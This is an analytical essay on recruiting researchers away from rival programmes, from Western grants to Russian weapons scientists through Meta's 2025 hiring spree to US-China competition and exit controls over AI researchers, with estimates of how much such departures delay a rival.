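Deborah Ball, a security analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, studied whether Western grants changed what scientists were willing to do. The US State Department paid for their survey to evaluate the centre. Between November 2002 and January 2003, a Russian polling firm interviewed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes. It picked names at random from lists of scientists who had won the centre's grants or applied unsuccessfully, and added randomly chosen staff who had never applied. Ball and Gerber deliberately included more applicants than a plain random sample would contain, so they gave applicants' answers less weight.

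The questionnaire covered topics including income, grants, morale and plans to emigrate. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) reported that about a fifth of the scientists would consider working in a "rogue" state such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. According to the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball, the figure was 21% overall, 12% among scientists who had received Western grants and 25% among the rest. Women, older scientists and those in or near Moscow were less willing, while experience of weapons research made no difference.

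These answers show much less than an intention to build weapons. The scientists said they would consider a job in their own field, which might not have involved weapons, and many people would consider a job they would never take.

The sample also left out the scientists who worried governments most. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused to let the interviewers into its institutes, so they visited only "open" ones, which had always done some civilian work. Even among these, they visited only institutes where someone had already received money from the centre. They also had to replace 130 selected scientists who were working abroad or somewhere distant, so some of those readiest to move had already gone. In 2004 Gerber and Ball had 600 scientists interviewed at 11 closed biological institutes, but the institutes insisted on using their own employees as interviewers. Professional attitudes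 there looked much like those at the open institutes, but Gerber and Ball did not trust the data enough to publish an analysis. The sociologist Valentin Tikhonov did get surveys done inside five nuclear cities and three missile enterprises. The Carnegie Endowment's *Study Commissioned by the Non-Proliferation Project* (2001) says the results pointed to a high potential for a significant percentage of weapons experts to sell their services.

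### Did the grants change minds?

Ball concluded from the gap between 12% and 25% that "the programs work". The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Half of the respondents had received Western grants, so each group had about 300 people, and a simple calculation gives the 13-point difference a margin of error of about six points. The margin would be somewhat wider after accounting for the weighting and for colleagues at the same institute tending to think alike.

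It is harder to tell whether the grants caused the difference. Scientists who win competitive grants may be more successful at home and have more to lose by leaving. They may also have already preferred working with Western colleagues. Either trait would have made a job in North Korea unappealing even without a grant.

Scientists who applied and failed would make a better comparison, because they too had sought Western support. But the 25% in Ball's lecture covers both them and scientists who had never applied. Only 12% of respondents, about 70 people, had applied and failed, so a separate figure for them would have had a margin of error of about ten points.

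Winning a Russian grant, like winning a Western one, takes ability and ambition. Yet Ball and Gerber reported in a conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, that Russian grants did not make scientists less willing to work in such states. Success in general therefore does not seem to explain the gap. But Russian grants tended to be small, and scientists who sought Western ones may already have been more attached to the West.

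The interviews could have produced part of the gap. Interviewers told respondents that the study would evaluate Western programmes supporting Russian science. Scientists who hoped for another grant had a reason to sound loyal, and those who had never received one had a reason to hint at what poverty might drive people to do. Both responses would make the grants look more effective than they were.

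The centre could have measured the grants' effect by choosing among equally good proposals by lottery and interviewing winners and losers a few years later. Without such a test, the grants probably reduced willingness, but by less than 13 points. Even a 13-point drop across all 69,218 participants would mean about 9,000 fewer scientists open to such work, at a cost of about $87,000 each. If the true effect was half as large, the cost was about $175,000 each. That is still well below the price of one staged conference, though most of the 9,000 would probably never have left to do such work anyway.

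### Why Russia withdrew

The CIA could approach Iranian scientists against their government's wishes, but the centre needed Russia's consent. In August 2010 President Dmitri Medvedev announced that Russia would leave the centre, and in 2011 Russia said it would do so by 2015. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* gives several reasons. Russian officials had long resented the centre's tax-free status, and the security agencies suspected it of exposing Russia to military and commercial espionage. The government also thought the centre's work was done, since most Soviet-era scientists had retired or died and science funding had recovered. The atomic energy ministry, which coordinated Russia's part in the centre, had become Rosatom, a state corporation that competed with the donor countries' nuclear companies.

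Tens of thousands of Russian scientists had benefited from the grants, but they no longer had enough political influence to save the centre. For nine months after the announcement, the people working on some 342 projects did not know whether their work could continue. Russia then agreed to let every project with approved funding finish.

Russia accepted foreign money for its weapons scientists while it could not pay them itself, and lost interest once it could. A government with well-funded AI companies would have even less reason to let a foreign organisation pay those companies' researchers to work on something else.

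American policy towards Russian scientists has since moved closer to poaching. In the 1990s the United States paid them to stay in Russia. More recently, Bill Foster, a physicist and Democratic member of Congress, proposed legislation that would bring the best of them out. T-invariant's *Brains Won't Drain Themselves* explains that the aim is to strengthen American science and to weaken the Russian government, which sanctions have made more dependent on its own researchers.

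## Hiring between AI companies, and what the losing side lost

Companies that build frontier AI often hire each other's researchers, mostly to gain their skills. Meta ran the best-known campaign in the summer of 2025. It wanted to catch up with its competitors, not to slow them, but OpenAI and Apple still lost people. Unlike the Iranian scientists whom the CIA approached, these researchers had nothing to fear if they refused, so the campaign gives some idea of what money alone can do.

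### Whom Meta hired, and for how much

Meta had lost senior staff, and its Llama 4 model had been poorly received, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley* (2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then set up a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. To hire Alexandr Wang as its head, Meta invested $14.3 billion in his company, Scale AI.

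*Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025) reported that four researchers left OpenAI for the new group in late June. By the end of the month, Meta had recruited about 20 senior researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology podcast. Fortune (2025) counted more than a dozen from OpenAI alone by late July. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, had worked on the original ChatGPT, and Meta made him the group's chief scientist. Meta also hired Ruoming Pang from Apple, where he ran the team that built the company's own AI models.

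Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The Decoder (2025) reported that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called Altman's remarks "dishonest". Bosworth told employees that $100 million was the total pay offered to some recruits, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Both men had an interest in how large the sum sounded, because Altman wanted to make Meta look desperate and Bosworth was addressing existing employees who earned far less. Fortune (2025) put the largest packages at up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year for some. Meta offered Pang tens of millions of dollars a year, according to people with knowledge of the matter cited by Fortune (2025).

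### How OpenAI and Apple responded

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, compared the poaching to a burglary in a memo that promised staff a review of their pay. In August 2025, OpenAI gave about 1,000 researchers and engineers special bonuses of up to several million dollars each. It later dropped the rule that new employees had to stay six months before they owned any of their shares, which made joining less risky.

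Accounts differ on how good the people OpenAI lost were. Cheng Lu, an OpenAI engineer, called the first departures a "huge loss" in a post he later deleted, while Altman said Meta had needed to go quite far down its list of targets. The Next Web (2026) found Altman's claim hard to reconcile with Meta's later hiring of five founding members of Thinking Machines, an AI start-up. But Altman was talking about OpenAI, and hires from a small start-up don't show whether OpenAI's best people stayed. Zhao's promotion is better evidence against Altman's claim.

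Apple had a harder time keeping people. A recruiter quoted by AppleInsider said Pang's exit had convinced the industry that Apple's AI engineers would leave for the right offer. Mark Lee, Tom Gunter, Bowen Zhang and Shuang Ma also went to Meta. Two more researchers had followed by January 2026, when MacDailyNews (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report of further departures, including a senior Siri executive. In all, at least seven people went from Apple to Meta in about half a year. This looks like the pattern Waldinger found in German universities, where losing a star made a department less attractive to other good scientists, though the Apple researchers also had large offers to consider.

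Apple also reorganised its AI leadership when its head of AI, John Giannandrea, retired. It put Amar Subramanya, who had come from Microsoft and before that spent 16 years at Google, in charge of its foundation models, according to DesignRush's *Apple's AI Chief Retires After Siri Failures Expose Marketing-Engineering Gaps*.

### What the two companies shipped afterwards

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, less than six weeks after the first four departures became public. The release is almost no evidence about whether the poaching delayed OpenAI, because most of the work on GPT-5 was finished before anyone left. In July OpenAI had postponed a different model, which anyone would be able to download. That is weak evidence that the poaching hurt, because OpenAI gave safety testing as the reason and released the model in August.

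Release dates are weak evidence of delay, because a company chooses them partly to suit its marketing, its chip supply and its competitors' launches. By October 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the departures did not cripple it, but they could still have delayed it by a week or by three months. Internal records would be better evidence, for instance if they showed which projects stalled when their leader resigned, but OpenAI has not published any.

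Suppose OpenAI lost a dozen (1.2%) of the roughly 1,000 people who received its bonuses and never replaced them. Under the illustrative Cobb-Douglas formula, a 24-month project would take three or four days longer. If each of the twelve did as much as ten ordinary colleagues, the delay would be about five weeks.

Apple is a less clear case of damage than it first seems, because its trouble began before Pang left in July 2025. By early that year its model builders thought they could have a new version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, ready by April, according to AppleInsider, but in March Apple postponed it to 2026 without consulting Pang's team. His departure cannot have caused that delay. Apple was also reportedly considering outside models for Siri before he resigned. In January 2026 it announced that its next generation of foundation models would be based on Google's Gemini, and in a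 joint statement the two companies promised a more personalised Siri later that year (Google, 2026).

Apple's programme was probably easy to recruit from because it was struggling and its managers ignored the people building the models, and the departures probably then made it harder for Apple to justify continuing alone. If so, poaching works best against programmes that are already failing, which a worried competitor has least reason to slow. OpenAI was the more important target, but it had plenty of other people who could do the work.

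Apple also limited the harm by buying models from Google when it could no longer easily build its own. Those models can restore Apple's products even if Apple does not rebuild its research team. A programme that other developers refuse to supply could not do this.

### What Meta gained

Meta's new group released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*). By September a later version ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, behind two Claude models from Anthropic (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). In October Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) gave Muse Wonder Full a score of 56, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra. *Muse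 Wonder et Wonder Full* (2026), in the French trade publication LeMagIT, also placed the new models level with GPT-6.1 Sol. Within about 15 months of the hiring spree, Meta had gone from an embarrassing release to the leading group, though a single index can't settle which company has the best model.

The recruits were only part of the reason. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a 14-month, ground-up overhaul and says the models were trained at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre. In an interview published by Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, Zuckerberg recalled committing about $100 billion or $200 billion at the end of 2025, before he had seen the new group's models. But Meta also had plenty of chips when it made Llama 4, and they weren't enough. Most likely, the new people and much more compute each made the other more useful.

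The recruitment also led to losses inside Meta. The company dissolved the team behind Llama and cut about 600 jobs in AI research and infrastructure in October 2025. It also lost Pang, whom it had hired from Apple. He left after about seven months to join OpenAI rather than return to Apple, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. In April 2026 three leaders of OpenAI's data-centre effort moved to Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026).

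Meta's success is discouraging for anyone worried about the technology itself. OpenAI showed no visible delay, and the frontier gained another strong competitor. The recruits knew what had worked and what had failed at their old companies, and that knowledge could spare Meta many expensive experiments. However, Meta kept its Muse Wonder models proprietary, so other developers can learn less from them than from its earlier Llama models, which anyone could download.

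### What the law allows

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. California, home to Meta, OpenAI and Apple, has refused to enforce most such clauses since 1872. Chinese law, by contrast, lets an employer impose a non-compete of up to two years if it pays compensation. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly held some staff to clauses of up to a year.

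These clauses protect a company that fears its methods will spread, but they do less for one that needs its people. If a researcher resigns and spends a year at home on full pay before starting the new job, neither company gets any work from them that year. This is close to the researcher leaving AI altogether, so it would suit an actor who wants frontier research as a whole to slow down. The main obstacle is persuading ambitious people to accept a year of idleness in a field that changes every few months.

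Trade-secret law restricts what people may take with them. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can sue over stolen secrets, but a court may not bar someone from a new job merely because of what that person knows. Taking documents can bring severe penalties. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who downloaded thousands of files before leaving Google's self-driving car project, was sentenced to 18 months in prison in 2020, though President Trump later pardoned him. Uber, which had hired him, had already settled with Google's sister company Waymo for shares worth about $245 million. What a researcher remembers, such as that a certain training method failed, is far harder to control. A recruiter who only wants to deprive a competitor of researchers can avoid most of this legal risk by telling recruits to bring nothing with them.

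Hiring talented people to deny them to a competitor, rather than to use them, also carries a legal risk. A US appeals court recognised this as "predatory hiring" in *Universal Analytics v. MacNeal-Schwendler* (1990), though it ruled for the hirer, which had put its recruits to work. The doctrine is part of monopoly law and would not apply to most companies, but it gives a dominant one a reason to use its recruits productively, which spreads their knowledge.

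Companies can't easily agree not to recruit each other's staff, either, so OpenAI and Apple had to compete to keep theirs. In 2010 the US Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other technology companies end agreements not to approach one another's employees.

### Why each further hire costs more

The first people to accept an offer are usually those least attached to their employer. To hire more, a recruiter must tempt people who like their work, have just had a raise, or expect their shares to multiply in value. New recruits' salaries also have to seem reasonable to existing staff. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reported that Meta's offers pushed up pay across the industry, so later recruits cost every company more, including Meta.

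An actor can also burden a rival with offers that researchers turn down, because the rival may have to pay those researchers more to keep them. As an invented example, if Meta's campaign led a competitor to raise pay by $1 million a year for each of 1,000 people, the competitor would spend an extra $1 billion a year, about a tenth of everything Anthropic spent in 2025. That money might otherwise have bought compute. Investors have been eager to give leading AI companies more capital, so the raise would probably slow them very little. It would slow a company short of money much more.

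The recruiter's costs grow faster than the damage to the rival. Hiring away 100 people from a rival's 1,000-person research staff, at $100 million each for the first year, would cost $10 billion and delay the rival's two-year project by about a month if the rival replaced nobody. Most people would accept far less than $100 million. But the rival would replace many of those who left, as Apple did by hiring a manager from Microsoft and OpenAI did by hiring Pang. It can also hire from universities and from abroad, though researchers face obstacles in moving between the United States and China.

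### When AI does more of the research

All of this assumes that people do the research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented the figure as one of several that would let the public follow how fast AI is taking over its own development.

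The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude rated the result on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, and none was fully autonomous.

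An AI company's model thus rated its own contribution, using only written records of the work. Those records would miss, for example, a lunch conversation that ends a doomed project. A share of tasks is also different from a share of value, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) pointed out that the index does not compare Claude with human researchers. Still, loose definitions alone cannot explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

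An outside check by METR, which spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, is consistent with this. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI itself responsible for much of the difference, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

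If AI simply adds to what people do, poaching becomes less effective as AI's share of the work grows. Suppose AI supplies 26% of a programme's research labour. Losing a tenth of the staff then removes 7.4% of the labour, and the 24-month project slips by about three weeks instead of a month. If AI supplies 90%, the project slips by three days. Recruiters also can't hire the AI away, because the models stay on their owner's servers.

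There is a good argument for the opposite conclusion. When each researcher directs many agents, a wrong decision wastes the work of all of them, so good judgement is worth more than it used to be. If someone decides how to spend $1 billion of compute a year, and their judgement saves a tenth of it compared with the next-best candidate, they are worth $100 million a year to the company, which makes Meta's offers look less eccentric. Faster research also makes vacancies more damaging. If a senior post takes three months to fill, a programme that now moves twice as fast loses twice as much progress in that time.

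The best evidence for this view comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. People usually made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. However, most of these people were not designing frontier models, and the study doesn't show how much worse a project goes when its best expert leaves and the second-best takes over.

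When a research director resigns, the agents and compute stay behind, so the programme loses only the difference between the old director's judgement and the new one's. AI may be narrowing that difference. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step as well as a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing the next step takes the same kind of skill as choosing a research direction for the year, though on a smaller scale.

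Estimates of how much labour matters also differ. Redwood Research guessed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. The Cobb-Douglas formula, with a labour weight of 0.4, gives nearly the same answer, 5.7 times. Anthropic had suggested a much higher figure, which Redwood took to be about 40 times. That would imply a labour weight of only 0.19, and losing a tenth of the staff would then delay the two-year project by about two weeks, even with no automation.

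For now, the few researchers with the best judgement are probably worth more to a frontier programme than they were in 2025, and average researchers are probably worth less. A recruiter would have to identify the best ones, whose employers also know who they are and pay them accordingly. Their extra value may not last. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that an unnamed contact at Anthropic had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, without offering evidence, that AI would surpass human researchers in about nine months. If that is roughly right, most of the harm that losing a researcher could do would come before the end of a four-year contract of the kind Meta offered.

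## The contest between the United States and China over AI researchers

Meta faced only contracts and counter-offers when it hired from OpenAI and Apple. A researcher moving between the United States and China also faces visas, security checks and, since 2026, Chinese limits on who may leave. Both governments treat AI researchers as a national resource and have adopted policies that affect where they can work.

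### Where leading researchers train and work

In September 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, the largest count so far of where leading AI researchers come from and where they end up. Ma and Yang used researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as a sample of the field's elite. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. With the help of AI tools, Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of the authors and found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022.

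The study defines a researcher's origin as the country of their first degree, regardless of citizenship. By that definition, 57% of the 2025 authors were Chinese, up from 46%, and 13% were American. The share of these Chinese authors who worked in China also rose, from 57% to 69%. The two increases contributed about equally to the growth in China's share of the workforce, but American recruiters can influence only the second. Without it, China's share would have grown by about six percentage points instead of thirteen.

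The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) reported that Ma attributed the change both to companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which have made it easier to find good AI jobs in China, and to tighter American visa rules, which have made it harder to leave. The United States still attracts far more researchers than it trains. It had a net gain of 2,145 people in the sample, while China had a net loss of 1,729. These figures cover moves made over whole careers, including some from long before 2022, rather than one year's migration, since they are close to the number of authors who work in each country minus the number who started there.

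The study's best-known figure is a ratio of 30 to 1, but news reports were unclear about what it compares. According to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States, one in China had "made the opposite journey". That could be an American who moved to China or a Chinese researcher who went home. The study's equivalent ratio for 2022 was 46 to 1, defined as the number of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for each US-origin researcher in China. Chinese researchers who return home do not count towards it. If someone studies at Tsinghua University, takes a doctorate at Stanford, works for OpenAI and then joins Tencent, the study counts them the same way as a Chinese researcher who never left China.

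The number of US-origin researchers in China must be tiny. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, and Ma and Yang found that this share had since risen by four points. The 2025 sample therefore includes roughly 1,500 Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States and, at a ratio of 30 to 1, about 50 US-origin researchers in China. Some of the 50 may be Chinese citizens who took their first degree in America. The 2022 edition used a much smaller sample, so a difference of a few people in China could account for much of the ratio's fall from 46 to 30.

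Conference papers are also an imperfect measure of who builds frontier AI. The leading American companies publish little about their best models, while several Chinese companies release theirs with detailed papers. Some of China's gain at NeurIPS may therefore reflect American companies publishing less.

### Chinese companies' hires from American laboratories

China has offered foreign researchers special visas and research grants but has attracted few, according to IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026). Chinese companies have done better with people who left China to study. Liu's *The returnees* (2026) reported that a growing number of AI researchers were going back. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead basic AI research at ByteDance. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which made Yao its chief AI scientist in December 2025. Moonshot AI's founder,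 Zhilin Yang, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before returning. Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?* says that the company's Kimi K3 model came close to the best American models at a lower cost.

Such cases attract attention partly because they are unusual. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed up on a sample of authors from the 2019 conference, including 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions. By 2025, 87 of the 100 were still in the United States and ten had returned to China, KrASIA reported. That is a loss of about 2% a year, which new arrivals could easily replace. However, these researchers were already established in America before the recent boom in Chinese AI, and may be more settled than today's doctoral students.

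DeepSeek, China's best-known AI company, owes less to researchers who returned from abroad than their prominence suggests. The Hoover Institution examined the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers, up to the one describing its V4 model of April 2026, and found that more than half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States returned to China, and those who had stayed longer were not noticeably less likely to return. The sample includes only people who worked on DeepSeek's papers, so it doesn't show whether most Chinese researchers in America eventually leave. Even if the United States had kept every Chinese student it trained, DeepSeek would still have had most of its team.

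Like Meta's recruits, the returnees have probably helped their new employers more than their departure has hurt the old ones.

Suppose the United States attracted enough researchers to reverse the recent change in the Carnegie figures, so that 57% of Chinese graduates worked in China instead of 69%. If Chinese AI companies lost staff in the same proportion, they would lose about a sixth of their researchers. Under the illustrative Cobb-Douglas formula, a 24-month project would then take roughly 26 months. The change would also take years, because most people decide where to live when they finish a degree or start a family, and only a fraction do either in any one year.

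### Rehman's case for recruitment as a weapon

The fullest argument for a deliberate American recruitment campaign comes from Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the US government. In *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, Rehman (2025) argued that a small number of people have always driven military technology, and that managing AI talent would matter far more than monitoring chips or models. He argued that the United States should keep its own talent, capture foreign talent and target the talent of its adversaries.

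To keep talent, Rehman wanted to stop Chinese companies with offices in Silicon Valley from recruiting experts at OpenAI, Meta or Google. Rehman argued that Americans who work for such companies should face the same disapproval as retired Western fighter pilots who train China's air force, and favoured a ban on US citizens working for Chinese AI companies, which the government might eventually impose. A ban would probably miss many of the people Chinese companies most want, because a Chinese citizen at an American laboratory could still accept an offer and go home.

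The argument for capturing foreign talent rests on Operation Paperclip and the case of Qian Xuesen. Under Paperclip, the United States secretly brought in more than 1,600 German scientists and engineers at the end of the Second World War. The recruits, some with Nazi pasts, helped build American rockets and chemical and biological weapons. Paperclip shows how much a country can gain from a rival's experts, but it is poor evidence that taking them slows a rival. Germany had already lost the war. The new rival was the Soviet Union, which rounded up about 3,000 German specialists and sent them east. It still gained German expertise, though the Americans had taken some of the best people.

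Qian was born in China and became one of America's leading rocket scientists at the California Institute of Technology. In 1950, during the Red Scare, US officials took away his security clearance. When he tried to return to China, they kept him in the country for five years, hoping that his knowledge would go out of date. They expelled him in 1955, and he still knew enough to found China's missile and space programmes. Dan Kimball, a former US Navy secretary, later called the expulsion "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Rehman used the case to argue for generous immigration rules, including permanent residence for everyone who earns a science or engineering doctorate at an accredited American university.

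Rehman's plan for targeting adversaries' talent goes beyond accepting people who apply. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, more than 100,000 information technology specialists left Russia. The Biden administration proposed easing visa requirements for Russians with advanced science degrees, but most of those who left ended up in Central Asia, Georgia or Armenia, largely because America and Europe would not give them visas. Russia then enticed many back with cheap mortgages and exemption from military service. This is a more useful precedent than Paperclip for a government hoping to attract a rival's talent, because these specialists had already decided to leave and did not have to be recruited secretly, and the United States lost them through its own visa system.

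One objection is that some recruits might be spies. Rehman answered that no Chinese-born or Russian-born AI scientist should stay in the United States without "draconian" vetting, though within legal limits that prevent racial profiling. Such vetting would make it harder to attract talent. About 42% of leading AI researchers in the United States took their first degree in China, and a researcher with offers from San Francisco and Shenzhen may well choose Shenzhen if the United States treats them as a suspect. The China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022 to combat economic espionage, suggests that suspicion also spreads to people who are not spies. Prosecutors charged several academics over undisclosed Chinese ties, and a number of the cases collapsed.

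A ban on working for Chinese companies also raises a question of fairness, because it would restrict researchers who have done nothing wrong based on what their employer's government might do with their work. Recruiting these researchers has risks too, since governments sometimes punish emigrants by targeting their relatives at home. Rehman acknowledged this risk and proposed letting the most valuable recruits bring their extended families.

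Rehman's article opens with Moe Berg, a former baseball player whom American intelligence sent to a lecture by the physicist Werner Heisenberg in Zurich in 1944, with orders to shoot Heisenberg if the talk suggested that Germany was close to building an atomic bomb. Rehman wrote that American officials might have to consider such methods again if an adversary took a clear lead in AI. Such methods would be force, and even discussing them weakens the case for recruitment, because it gives China a reason to guard its researchers more closely.

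### How China restricts travel by AI researchers

China has long limited foreign travel by nuclear scientists, executives of state companies and some academics. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that it had extended these limits to leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, requiring them to get approval before going abroad. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a news report republished by ChinaTechNews, linked the change to fears that Western companies were poaching top researchers.

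The State Council, China's cabinet, then issued a new national regulation in July, which took effect on 15 September. 新华网's *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, gives the official text. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central government departments may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken the rules on export control, technology transfer or similar matters in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Bans for other offences under the same article, such as obtaining travel documents by fraud, last between six months and three years, but bans on these security grounds have no stated limit. Article 6 requires officials to tell the person in writing why they may not leave and how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

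Commentators disagree about how broadly Article 4 applies. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), by CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on trade controls, says the article gives a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken a particular export rule. Song and Guan, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read it more narrowly. They say a ban requires both a violation and a danger to national security, so officials may not ban someone merely for their occupation or employer. The wording supports the lawyers' reading. China's immigration agency has also denied that the regulation will restrict normal travel, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026).

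Even under the narrow reading, recruiters face a serious problem. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access or even conversation could count as transferring controlled technology abroad. They single out core teams that relocate and employees who join overseas competitors. An engineer who discusses work in an interview with a foreign employer might therefore commit the violation that justifies a ban. Officials do not always have to explain a ban, so the engineer might learn of it only at the airport.

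Article 4 also does not easily explain the limits reported in May, which apply to people who have not been accused of anything. Those limits seem to work through private instructions rather than published law, so their extent is hard to establish.

The same is true of their extension to families. On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies now needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, stressed that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether it covered every restricted person's family. Article 4 does not mention relatives. According to 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, officials planned to add more names over time, and outside observers suspected that the real aim was to stop whole families from fleeing. If so, the rule lets officials send a valuable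 engineer to a conference abroad with less risk of losing them, because someone whose children are at home has a strong reason to come back.

### The undoing of Meta's purchase of Manus

Buying a company is a quick way to recruit a team that already works well together. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, for about $2 billion. The founders started Manus in China and later moved its headquarters to Singapore, so the sale might have seemed outside Beijing's control.

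Chinese authorities reportedly barred Manus's chief executive from leaving the country in March 2026, according to CISTEC. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, reports that China eventually made Meta cancel its deal with Manus and also took steps to limit American investment in companies with sensitive technology.

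China could enforce its wishes because a company like Manus depends more on its people than on where it is headquartered. Registering in Singapore did not protect an executive who was in China, and an acquirer that wants a team has little use for it without its leader. The cancellation may not have returned everything, since Meta's engineers still know whatever they learned about how Manus built its product. But Beijing probably cared more about deterring other founders from selling than about recovering one company's secrets.

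China's exit controls have made its start-ups harder to sell and to fund. Venture capitalists who back a Chinese AI company hope to profit when it lists its shares or a larger company buys it, and the buyers who pay the most are often American. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) describes investors' alarm at the new rules. Ambitious founders may respond by leaving China before they have built anything the government would want to restrict.

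### American rules that keep people apart

The United States also restricts whom its people may work for. In October 2022, along with new limits on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, the Commerce Department required "US persons" to get a licence before helping to develop or produce chips at Chinese plants that make advanced ones. For logic chips, which process data, "advanced" meant roughly the 14- and 16-nanometre generations and newer. US persons include American citizens wherever they live, permanent residents, and anyone in the United States. American equipment makers withdrew staff from Chinese plants within days. Executives and engineers who had moved to China but kept American citizenship or permanent residence had to choose between that status and their job.

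The rule took skilled people away from a rival without anyone having to hire them. It worked on chipmaking because running an advanced plant takes tacit knowledge that equipment makers' engineers carry from one customer to the next. It is impossible to say how much delay the rule caused on its own, because the same package also cut off the equipment those engineers serviced. The rule does not cover AI models, so an American can still work for DeepSeek without a licence under it. Rehman's proposed ban would close that gap, but it would affect far fewer people, because American-trained engineers were important to Chinese chip plants, while DeepSeek recruited mostly within China.

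American visa policy makes recruitment harder. In 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's strategy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. Ma and Yang cite that proclamation as one likely reason why more Chinese researchers now stay at home. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) that Ma used a Washington Post article to urge the government to revoke the proclamation. The site also cites an analysis by The Economist, which found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 held at least one degree from a Chinese university.

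In September 2025 Trump also imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main way American employers hire skilled foreigners. The fee is small compared with what Meta paid its recruits, but it matters far more to universities and young start-ups, where many researchers begin.

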